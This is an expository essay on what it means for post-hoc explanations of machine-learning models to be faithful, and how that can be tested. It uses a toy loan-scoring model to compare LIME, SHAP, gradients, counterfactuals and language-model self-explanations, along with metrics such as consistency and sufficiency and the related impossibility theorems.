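# Faithfulness of post-hoc explanations: why it is hard to define and test, and why it should be checked before user studies

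## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what can go wrong with it?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. A separate method, called an explainer, produces it after the model has been trained. The explanation is faithful if it is true of the model. An unfaithful explanation can be worse than none, because it leaves the reader with a false belief about the model and no particular reason to doubt it.

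A model is a mathematical function with anywhere from a handful to billions of adjustable numbers. Training means running the function on many past cases and adjusting the numbers until the outputs come close to the known answers. A lender, for example, would train a model on the records of earlier borrowers and use it to turn a new application into a score. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained model follows, and it is often too complicated for anyone to do so. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies of the models behind chatbots are encoded in the billions of computations performed for every word, and that the developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a function a "black box" if it is too complicated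 for a person to understand or if its owner keeps it secret.

Some black boxes don't need explaining. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of sorting mail by postal code. People don't ask for explanations of such a system, either because its mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that it works. They argue that explanations are needed when people cannot fully state what they want from the model. A lender may want fair decisions but be unable to define fairness in a way a computer can optimise. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol levels and ignore whether patients will stick to the treatment. Accuracy figures will not reveal either problem, but examining what drives the output might.

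### Readable models and explained ones

One way to avoid these problems is to train a model that people can read. Rudin's main example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, but a learning algorithm found three if-then rules about age and past crimes that predict re-arrest equally well. The rules need no separate explanation because they are the whole model.

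Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." For a complicated model, they build a second, simpler model that people can read instead. The two models may disagree, and Rudin objects that anyone looking for an error must now troubleshoot both.

Readable models no longer have to be tiny. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers) and a layer of human-understandable concepts, such as sports or sarcasm, built in from the start of training. Each of its output scores is the exact sum of contributions from those concepts plus a remainder that belongs to none of them. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similarly sized open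 models trained with 2 to 16 times more computing power.

A claim that a model is "readable by design" still needs checking. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of attention weights, which set how much one word counts in the processing of another. Researchers had considered these weights a readable part of language models until later experiments cast doubt on how well they reflect what the model does.

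### A loan model small enough to check

With a real black box nobody can hold an explanation up against the truth. A toy model allows it. Suppose a lender scores applications on three yes/no features:

- A: a recent missed payment
- B: a high card balance
- C: a short credit history

The denial score starts at 0.1. It rises by 0.5 if A or B is present, and by 0.3 if C is present. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", that is

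denial score = 0.1 + 0.5 × max(A, B) + 0.3 × C.

Because the rule uses "or", a missed payment or a high balance alone adds the full 0.5, and an applicant with both still gets 0.5, not 1.0. The applicant in question has all three features and wants to know why the score is 0.9.

### Kinds of post-hoc explanation

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one output at a time. It makes many altered copies of the case by switching features off at random, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with copies closer to the original counting more. The weights are the explanation. If a model diagnoses a patient with flu, for example, sneezing and headache might count for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue against it. LIME only requires the weighted sum to match the model near the case being explained, and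 Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is strongly nonlinear even there, there may be no faithful explanation of this form.

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. A player's Shapley value is how much the payoff rises when that player joins, averaged over every possible order in which the players could join. In SHAP, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff.

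The loan model can serve as an example if we count a feature that has not yet arrived as a "no". C adds 0.3 whenever it arrives. A adds 0.5 if it comes before B, which happens in three of the six possible orders, and nothing if it comes after, so its average is 0.25. B also averages 0.25, for the same reason. The three values sum to 0.8, which is the difference between the starting score of 0.1 and the applicant's 0.9. Lundberg and Lee prove that their way of dividing the output is the only one with this property and two other reasonable ones. Yet the short credit history (C) ranks first, even though the rule about missed payments and balances changes the score by more.

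Real features rarely have a natural value that means "absent", so SHAP has to substitute values from other cases. Madsen and colleagues object that common substitutes for a missing feature produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the model's response to those inputs may be poor evidence of the feature's actual role.

The classic explainer for images is the gradient heat-map from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). It ranks pixels by how much a tiny change in each would move the score for a given class, such as "dog", and can be computed with a single backward pass through the network. Heat-maps can leave out a great deal. Rudin prints two for the same photograph, one as evidence for a Siberian husky and the other as evidence for a transverse flute, and they look essentially alike.

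Explanations that assign a number to each feature, such as LIME, SHAP and heat-maps, are called feature attributions. An explanation that marks some features as important, without assigning numbers, is called a rationale.

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank turns down a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have secured the loan. For the toy model, one such explanation would be that a longer credit history, all else equal, would have lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.6. Wachter and colleagues prefer the smallest possible changes, and they acknowledge that a counterfactual describes how the decision depends on outside facts, not how the model works internally.

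Explanations can also be ordinary text. Sometimes a second system trained on human-written explanations produces them. It is now common to ask a large language model to explain its own answer, and the result is called a self-explanation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful". One reason they give is that the model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how that process reached the answer.

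### Faithfulness and plausibility

Plausibility and faithfulness are different properties. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Other writers call faithfulness "fidelity" or "descriptive accuracy", and its exact definition is in dispute. Plausibility depends on the audience. Herrewijnen and colleagues imagine a diagnosis in technical language that convinces a layperson, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. Faithfulness does not depend on who is reading, because it is a relation between the explanation and the model.

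An explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer. Anthropic traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its older language models, as it added 36 and 59. Two pathways ran in parallel, one estimating the total and the other finding the exact last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn, in which one adds the units and carries the 1. That is a correct way to add the numbers, but the tracing showed a different process. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, though it seems unlikely that the missing part would turn the two pathways into carrying the 1. Anthropic guesses that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

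An explanation can also be faithful but look implausible, and this kind can be more useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME's explanation of one output gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These are absurd reasons for assigning a message to atheism, but "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation had therefore probably revealed a real fault, which an explainer designed to please its readers would have hidden.

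In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to people's subjective demands may end up, deliberately or not, with "misleading but plausible explanations". Lipton compared this to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation, and mistakes it for the model's actual reasoning.

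Plausible explanations can still be true. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested the self-explanations of 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Five other models predicted how each of the 18 would answer a slightly altered question, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. The explanations closed between 11 and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. But in roughly 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model under test, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Self-explanations are therefore informative on average, but a reader who has only one cannot tell whether it is informative or misleading.

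### Three levels of evaluation, and a claim about their order

Doshi-Velez and Kim classify evaluations of explanations by how much they involve people. Functional evaluation, which they call "functionally-grounded", involves no people. A computer scores the explanation on a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features it uses.

Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task. The participants can be laypeople, which keeps costs down. They might pick the better of two explanations, or they might do forward simulation, which means predicting the model's output from an input and its explanation.

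In application-grounded evaluation, real people do the real task. If a model is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the experimenter checks whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard this as strong evidence of success because it directly tests what the system is for, but they admit that it takes a lot of time and effort.

Both kinds of evaluation with people are user studies. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) describe user studies as the field's current gold standard. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought functional evaluation was most appropriate once experiments with people had already shown that a type of model was understandable. But the stand-ins they had in mind mostly concern readability, which is separate from whether an explanation is true of the model. Testing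 whether it is true by computation alone would also count as functional evaluation.

Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why do explanations fail?* that both users and machine-learning practitioners often overlook faithfulness, and that it is hard to define and evaluate even for people who want to control for it. In their view, developers should still assess faithfulness before anything else about an explanation, because the task is purely technical and every later assessment builds on the result.

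## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful?

Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, and this is still the usual definition. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) starts from it. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) wrote that they knew of no better one. They also quote Lyu and colleagues, who call it "only a loose description" and add that researchers often define faithfulness by whatever metric they are using.

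The least precise part of the definition is "reasoning process". A model multiplies and adds numbers, and it isn't obvious which parts of that arithmetic count as its reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg raised this question themselves, along with the harder question of how anyone could compare two reasoning processes to see whether they match.

### Comparing two reasoning processes

Computer scientists ask a similar question about when two programs carry out the same algorithm. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no precise rule can settle it. One example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two given numbers. The textbook version divides repeatedly, keeping the remainder each time. For 48 and 18 the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6, the last remainder before 0. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller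 number from the larger until the two are equal, so 48 and 18 become 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6. Subtraction takes more steps, but a child who has not learned division can do it. Yet mathematicians call both versions Euclid's algorithm, and they become the same program on a computer so primitive that the natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction.

Blass and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement about when two programs are the same algorithm to taste, and more of it to purpose. Someone programming a phone may count two programs as different because one needs more memory, while a mathematician who wants to use the idea in a proof will not care. A series of tiny changes can also turn a program into one that nobody would call the same. A later paper with the same title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), proposes replacing the yes-or-no answer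 with a measure of distance between programs.

The problem also occurs in neural networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add whole numbers that wrap around at 59, as hours wrap around at 12. Some networks learned a method the paper calls the Clock, which represents each number as a point on a circle, adds the two angles and reads off the result. Others learned the Pizza, which also puts the numbers on a circle but averages the two points, giving a point inside the circle, and works out which "pizza slice" that point lies in. Small changes to a network's settings could change which method it learned, even with the same training data.

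In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same abstract algorithm and differ only in how they implement it. This view and the view that the networks use different algorithms can both be right, because an account of the abstract algorithm is true of both networks even though a detailed account of the Clock is false of a Pizza network. We therefore have to choose a level of detail before we can judge whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning.

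### Internal computation or outward behaviour

Another question is whether a faithful explanation must match the model's internals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the steps to match, so if the explanation is written as a step-by-step procedure, its intermediate results should be close to the network's activations at each layer, for inputs from a specified data distribution.

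The loan model from the previous section shows the difference between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. Its denial score was 0.1 + 0.5 × max(A, B) + 0.3 × C, where A is a missed payment, B a high balance and C a short credit history. Suppose another programmer replaces max(A, B) with A + B − A × B. With yes/no features, both expressions give 1 if either problem is present and 0 otherwise, so the two programs return the same score for every applicant. The statement "the model adds A and B and subtracts the overlap" is therefore behaviourally faithful to both programs but explanatorily faithful only to the new one. An applicant has no reason to care about this difference, but the lender might if it replaced the yes/no features with graded ones, because an applicant with 0.5 on both A and B would get 0.5 from the old expression and 0.75 from the new.

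Many researchers settle for a definition based on the model's behaviour. Mayne and colleagues propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, because that is the main use people have for explanations. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) similarly measures the faithfulness of any explanation that can itself produce predictions by the gap between those predictions and the model's. Parcalabescu and Frank object that this is a different property from faithfulness. They reviewed the existing tests of written explanations and concluded that, because all of them look only at outputs, they measure whether a model is consistent with itself. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 would help an observer predict the model's correct sums, but the tracing showed that the model did something else.

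Internal faithfulness is hard to test directly because researchers lack a description of a network's numbers at a level people can use. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, anyone with access to the network can read every one of those numbers exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* is therefore only half right when it gives the common answer that researchers have to use proxies because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly.

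Their definition goes layer by layer, and layers may be the wrong units. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), including Ayonrinde, note in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that a layer's boundaries need not fall where a meaningful step begins or ends. They instead divide the model into components and require that one could rebuild each component from its explanation to within a chosen tolerance. The interpreter also chooses how to measure the error and on which inputs. Ordinary inputs show whether the explanation fits what the model normally does, but checking whether it gets the causes right takes deliberate interventions. So the internal notion of faithfulness also depends on choices and comes in degrees.

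### Three assumptions beneath the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg started with the tests that researchers were already using and worked out what would have to be true for those tests to make sense. They identified three assumptions, without necessarily endorsing them.

**The model assumption** is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Two tests follow from it. First, an explainer is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. Wiegreffe and Pinter, for instance, trained models to mimic an original model's decisions while yielding different explanations. Second, an explanation is unfaithful if following it leads to different decisions from the model's.

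The two loan programs violate the assumption. They give the same yes/no decision on every application but compute the score differently, so an explainer that correctly described their inner workings would give two different explanations and fail the test. Clock and Pizza networks are a more realistic but less clean example. They can give the same answers, but the distance between the two numbers affects a Pizza network's confidence in the correct answer and has little effect on a Clock network's.

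However, it is still true that the same reasoning on the same input leads to the same prediction, which is half of the assumption. An explanation whose predictions differ from the model's therefore cannot be a full and accurate account of the model's reasoning. Comparing the two sets of predictions can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but not that it is faithful.

Many papers base the measure they call fidelity on this second test. It suits surrogates, which are simple models trained to imitate a complicated one and then interpreted in its place. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) describes the usual procedure, which is to run both models on the same cases and see how far their predictions differ. The surrogate has to match the model's predictions even when they are wrong.

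Suppose the lender denies everyone with a score of 0.5 or more. The surrogate "deny if there is a missed payment or a high balance" agrees with the model on all eight combinations of features. Its fidelity to the decisions is perfect, even though it leaves out credit history, which moves the score by 0.3 but never changes a decision. The simpler surrogate "deny if there is a missed payment" disagrees with the model only on applicants who have a high balance and no missed payment, so its fidelity depends on how common those applicants are. They account for two of the eight combinations, so its fidelity is 75% if all eight are equally common, but 99% if only one applicant in a hundred is like that.

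**The prediction assumption** is that a model makes similar decisions on two similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. An explainer is therefore unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. A researcher can test this by changing the input slightly without changing the output, and checking whether the explanation changes. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this test is better for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, since a proof would require checking an enormous number of inputs. The test is also hard to apply to text, because one cannot change a word by a tiny amount.

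The loan model gives a counterexample here too. Suppose two applicants each have a missed payment and a short credit history, and the second also has a high balance. Both score 0.9. For the first applicant, SHAP assigns 0.5 to the missed payment and 0.3 to the credit history. For the second, the missed payment gets only 0.25, and credit history becomes the top feature. Under the test, this shift would count against SHAP, but the model does treat the two applicants differently. Clearing up the missed payment would cut the first applicant's score to 0.4 and leave the second's at 0.9. A difference in one of three features is admittedly large, but the same thing could happen with three hundred features.

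Bove and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, and that faithful explanations will then change abruptly too. They add that the inputs a reader considers similar may not be the ones the model treats as similar.

**The linearity assumption** is that some parts of the input matter more than others to the model's reasoning, and that each part contributes independently. If so, a heat-map can be faithful, and we can test it by erasing features of the input. Erasing the features with the highest values in the heat-map should change the output, and erasing those with the lowest should not. Most tests in common use are versions of this one.

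Features often don't contribute independently. For the applicant with all three problems, erasing only the missed payment or only the high balance doesn't change the score, because either one has the same effect as both together. Erasing only the credit history lowers the score by 0.3. The three separate effects add up to 0.3, but erasing all three together lowers the score by 0.8.

Erasing features one at a time can also overstate their total effect. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a hypothetical credit model in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Delinquency independently adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, for a total of 9.5. Erasing either of the two linked features removes the whole 4, so the four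 separate effects add up to 13.5. Erasure therefore ranks the linked features first, while Shapley values split the 4 evenly between them and rank them last, with 2 each. Both calculations are correct, and the problem lies in asking how much each feature contributed when two of them only have an effect together.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that researchers mostly used these assumptions to show that an explainer was *not* faithful, by finding a case where it failed. They thought this was unproductive because such a search will nearly always succeed. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and will differ from that reasoning on some inputs. They consider a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that will probably never be found.

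They wanted researchers to develop a graded measure instead, which would let them call a method "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice. The grade could vary by model and task. A method might be good enough for judging whether a film review is positive but not for question answering. The grade could also vary by region of the input space, so that researchers could rely on a method for some kinds of input even though it fails on others.

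The argument seems right for large networks, but it does not hold for every model, since one can print the loan model's whole formula and lose nothing. A grade is also usually an average, so it can hide where an explanation fails. The surrogate with 99% fidelity is wrong about exactly those applicants who have a high balance and no missed payment. This is a reason to prefer grades for regions or single cases where one can get them. Jacovi and Goldberg left the exact mathematics as a challenge to the field.

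### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, took up the challenge for models that sort inputs into classes. Write f(x) for the model's output on an input x, and e(x) for the explanation. They measure two properties, each of them a probability between 0 and 1:

- Consistency at x is the probability that f(x′) = f(x) for a random input x′ that receives the same explanation, so that e(x′) = e(x).
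- Sufficiency at x is the probability that f(x′) = f(x) for a random input x′ to which the explanation e(x) applies, whether or not x′ received it.

Their example is a model that names the landscape in a photograph. It labels one picture "savannah", with the explanation "contains a zebra". Consistency requires other pictures with the same explanation to get the same label. Sufficiency requires every picture that contains a zebra to get the label "savannah", even one whose explanation was "contains a baobab tree". Averaging over all inputs gives a score for the explainer as a whole.

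Consistency and sufficiency can differ for the same explanation. Suppose the lender explains each decision by naming the feature with the highest SHAP value, and all eight combinations of features are equally common. The applicant with all three problems is denied, with the explanation "short credit history". The only other applicants who get this explanation have a short history but neither of the other problems, and they score 0.4 and are approved. Half of the people with this explanation are therefore denied, so its consistency is 0.5. The explanation applies to everyone with a short history, and three of the four combinations that include a short history lead to denial, so its sufficiency is 0.75. The explanation "recent missed payment" would have had a sufficiency of 1, because everyone with a missed payment is denied.

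Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP has perfect consistency. Their proof concerns the full list of SHAP values, so it doesn't contradict the example. The values add up to the output minus a constant, so two inputs with the same list must have the same output. That guarantee no longer holds when the list is reduced to its top feature. LIME is not perfectly consistent even with its full list of weights, since inputs that look the same in its simplified form can have different outputs. For a small decision tree that stands in for a complicated model, consistency and sufficiency are equal, and both measure how well the tree captures the model's predictions, so the framework includes a version of fidelity as a special case.

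These definitions are behavioural, and consistency is rather easy to satisfy. Dasgupta and colleagues show that it equals the accuracy of one method of guessing the model's output from the explanation alone. An explainer that gave "short credit history" for every denial and "long credit history" for every approval would have a perfect consistency score of 1, whatever the applicants' histories were. Sufficiency is more demanding here because it covers everyone who actually has a short history, whatever explanation they were given.

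Both scores, like fidelity, depend on the data. Dasgupta and colleagues divided a standard income dataset into two populations with different shares of high and low earners, and compared four explainers on each. Anchors, which returns an if-then rule, had the highest consistency in one population (0.93), and SHAP had the highest in the other (0.89). They conclude that nobody should deploy an explainer without checking it on the population it will be used on.

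Such a check is sometimes impossible. An explainer for film reviews that highlights every word is perfectly consistent and sufficient by definition, since no two different reviews share an explanation. But this also means that there are no reviews with matching explanations to compare, and the estimated score came out as 0. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that when every explanation is unique, no finite sample is enough to distinguish a perfect explainer from one whose true scores are 0.5.

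### Can an explainer be faithful by design?

Bove and colleagues, who argue for checking faithfulness before user studies, use a different idea of it. They call an explainer "dysfunctional" when it fails to meet the mathematical objectives its designers set. Some explainers search for a solution and may not find a good one. For example, a program that looks for the smallest change that would reverse a loan rejection might return a change that leaves the applicant rejected, which makes the explanation false. Gradient heat-maps involve no search because the computer calculates them directly from a closed formula. Bove and colleagues therefore consider such methods "functional by design" and their explanations faithful.

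A gradient is a true statement about the model. It gives the rate at which the score would change if one feature changed by a tiny amount. But it may not explain why the model gave its output, which is what people want to know. Suppose the lender's model returned only "deny" or "approve", coded as 1 and 0, and the features were continuous. A tiny change would almost never alter the decision, so the gradient would be zero for every feature. That gradient would be correct, but it wouldn't explain why the applicant was denied.

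Dasgupta and colleagues' framework gives a more exact objection, which is that gradients without the model's starting level are not perfectly consistent, and so are not faithful by design. Inputs with the same gradient can have different outputs. In a model that is a plain weighted sum, for example, the gradient is the same everywhere, so approved and denied applicants would all receive the same explanation.

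Yang and colleagues go further and write that no post-hoc explanation of a single output is fully faithful. They give little argument for this beyond the fact that such explanations are post-hoc and local, and the claim is hard to reconcile with SHAP's perfect consistency. Jacovi and Goldberg give a better reason for caution when they warn that a model called readable by design still needs checking, which applies equally to explainers. For example, an explainer whose formula gave every feature a value of 1 would always meet its specification but reveal nothing about any model.

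Bove and colleagues accept that gradient methods have problems, but they classify the remaining ones as something other than unfaithfulness, such as instability or conflict with other explainers. Part of the dispute is therefore over labels. But the label matters for their main argument. If faithfulness means that the explainer satisfies its own formula, then a gradient heat-map automatically passes the check that should come before all others.

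### A requirement with parts left open

There are many proposed definitions of faithfulness, but Shanklin and colleagues think the word has a settled, though incomplete, meaning. They try to say exactly what is missing from the requirement, which Jacovi and Goldberg called "vague and incomplete" in a 2021 paper.

One paper rewrites eight published tests of faithfulness in a common form with three choices to specify: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. It then considers three possible reasons why such tests disagree.

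Researchers may have rival concepts of faithfulness, as people have rival concepts of fairness or privacy. They would then disagree about which facts about the model an explanation has to match. Or they may share a concept that is too general to apply as it stands and fill in the details differently, which Shanklin and colleagues call a difference of specification. The third possibility is measurement error, where researchers agree on what they want to measure but their measurements are off by different amounts.

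They argue that specification fits better than rival concepts because all eight tests apply the same standard, which is whether an explanation is right about the scores the model gives to the original and altered inputs. They argue that it also fits better than measurement error because their rewritten versions of the tests rank explanations exactly as the originals do, so the tests differ in the quantity they define and not in how well they estimate it. More validation would reduce measurement error, but the tests would still measure different quantities.

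They also argue, without relying on the eight tests, that an explanation often leaves open what it is supposed to be accurate about. Suppose the lender's explanation for the applicant with all three problems is a rationale containing only the missed payment. It might mean that the missed payment was enough for a denial, which is true because a missed payment alone gives a score of 0.6. Or it might mean that the denial depended on the missed payment, which is false because the high balance would have kept the score at 0.9 without it. The rationale is therefore faithful only on the first reading, and testing can't show which reading is correct. On this view, someone with two conflicting faithfulness scores should ask which reading suits the explanation's purpose. The answer may depend on the explanation's audience and the law as well as the model.

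The argument from accuracy is the more convincing of the two. The case against rival concepts depends heavily on the choice of tests, because the common form only allows tests that use the model's output scores, so none of the eight could have looked inside the model. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They cover feature attributions and rationales for single outputs, but not counterfactuals or written explanations. They treat the model as fixed, which excludes tests that remove features and retrain it. They also concede that some choices, such as what to replace a removed feature with, might belong under measurement rather than specification.

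Within those limits, their diagnosis is persuasive, but it does not settle the older dispute over whether explanations should match a model's internal computation or only its behaviour. Shanklin and colleagues' example of what rival concepts of faithfulness would look like closely resembles that dispute. One concept requires the model's internal computation to run through the explanation, while the other requires only that the score fall when the features in the explanation are removed.

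## Can a short explanation be faithful to the whole model?

A post-hoc explanation must be simpler than the model to be usable. Rudin concludes that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the original model unnecessary. Jacovi and Goldberg reach a similar conclusion through the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. A model with 30 yes/no features can give a separate score to each of more than a billion feature combinations, while a feature attribution for one of its outputs has only 30 numbers. If we round all the scores and attribution numbers to two decimal places, there are far more possible models than attributions, so many different models must share the same attribution.

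This proves that a short explanation cannot identify the model, but the explanation can still be true. "A missed payment is enough for a denial" is true of the loan model and of countless others. Rudin's conclusion also requires that the explanation stand in for the model on every input, as a surrogate does. A surrogate that differs from the model must be wrong on some inputs, but the argument doesn't establish how often. Rudin worries that a surrogate with 90% agreement is wrong 10% of the time, and that a reader who can't tell which 10% can't trust any of it. That is a strong objection to 90% agreement, but we have to measure the agreement to know whether it is 90% or 99.99%.

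A shorter explanation may still cover everything the reader asked about. For example, the surrogate that left out credit history still matched every decision of the loan model. Rudin would reply that the lender should then use the surrogate itself. That is sensible advice, but she would be conceding that the surrogate was faithful to the decisions.

### Why no two numbers fit the loan model

The loan model shows a more specific limit. For the applicant with all three problems, removing only the missed payment (A) or only the high balance (B) does not change the score, but removing both lowers it by 0.5.

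Suppose an explanation gives A the number a and B the number b, and the reader predicts the effect of removing features by adding up their numbers. Removing A alone then requires a = 0, removing B alone requires b = 0, and removing both requires a + b = 0.5. No pair of numbers can satisfy all three. One can only choose where the errors fall:

| Numbers for A and B | Error when removing A | Error when removing B | Error when removing both |
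|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 and 0.25 (SHAP) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.17 and 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

No pair can do better in its worst case than the last row, which is one sixth rounded up. If a and b were both below one sixth, their sum would be more than one sixth below 0.5.

The explanation fails here because it adds up separate effects, not because it is short. The sentence "either problem adds 0.5, and having both adds no more" is short and exactly right. But a model with 30 features has 435 pairs that might interact like this, plus larger groups, and no short text could list every exception if there were many.

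### The "no free lunch" theorem

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that this kind of trade-off is general. They first showed that eight popular explainers, including LIME, gradient heat-maps and KernelSHAP (a common way of computing SHAP values), work in the same way. Each takes a neighbourhood of altered copies of the input and finds the weighted sum that best matches the model there. They differ in which copies they use and how they measure the mismatch. For example, occlusion removes one feature at a time, which gives the first row of the table. KernelSHAP removes features in all combinations, which gives the second.

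The theorem compares an explanation with the best possible weighted sum. Each weighted sum has a largest error over all inputs, and d is the smallest of these largest errors. However well an explanation fits the model in its own neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in some other neighbourhood. This is because every weighted sum, by the definition of d, is off by at least d on some input, and we can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input.

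For the loan model, d is 0.125. The formula 0.225 + 0.25A + 0.25B + 0.3C is off by exactly that much on all eight combinations, and no other weighted sum has a smaller worst error. (The limit in the table was higher because those numbers had to start from the applicant's actual score of 0.9.)

The theorem holds for any class of simple models, not only weighted sums, and for any measure of error that is zero exactly when the explanation and the model agree. The framework does not cover some heat-map methods, such as Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT. If the model belongs to the simple class, d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out.

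This result is also weaker than its name suggests, because an explanation may fail only in a neighbourhood nobody cares about. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone specifies a neighbourhood, and that the best explanation is then the one fitted there. Their experiments support this. They trained a network to predict life expectancy from data on countries, asked each explainer for the least important features, and altered those features to see how much the prediction changed. When they replaced the features with zeros, LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion were among the best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients did better.

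### What a SHAP value leaves open

For some explainers, naming the neighbourhood is not enough. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examine methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the attributions for all features sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of reference cases.
- A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

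SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

Suppose a model scores loan applicants on income alone, with higher scores being better. One applicant gets 0.6, and the average over past applicants is 0.4, so completeness forces the attribution for income to be 0.2. The applicant wants to know whether earning slightly more would help, but the attribution doesn't depend on that. One model's score might rise with income around this applicant and another's might fall, yet both could give this applicant 0.6 and average 0.4 if they differ suitably at other incomes, and the attribution would then be 0.2 for both. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because each feature's own function can rise or fall around the applicant's value without changing that feature's attribution.

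The general theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature varies continuously around the input, and some reference cases lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the possible models include ones that show either of the behaviours being compared near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition. The theorem applies to any two local behaviours, such as "rises with income" and "falls with income", and any rule for guessing between them from the attribution. For the least favourable model in each case, the rule's probability of being right about the first behaviour and its probability of being right about the second add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

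The theorem does not cover the loan model, whose features have only two values. It also concerns a different problem, which can arise with a single feature. The problem in the table arose because A and B overlap.

The theorem also doesn't imply that SHAP values are false. The 0.2 correctly states how far the applicant's score is above average. But it is a mistake to infer from a positive value that more income would help, or from a zero that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues describe researchers who made the second mistake in a study of cancer trials, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measured outcome.

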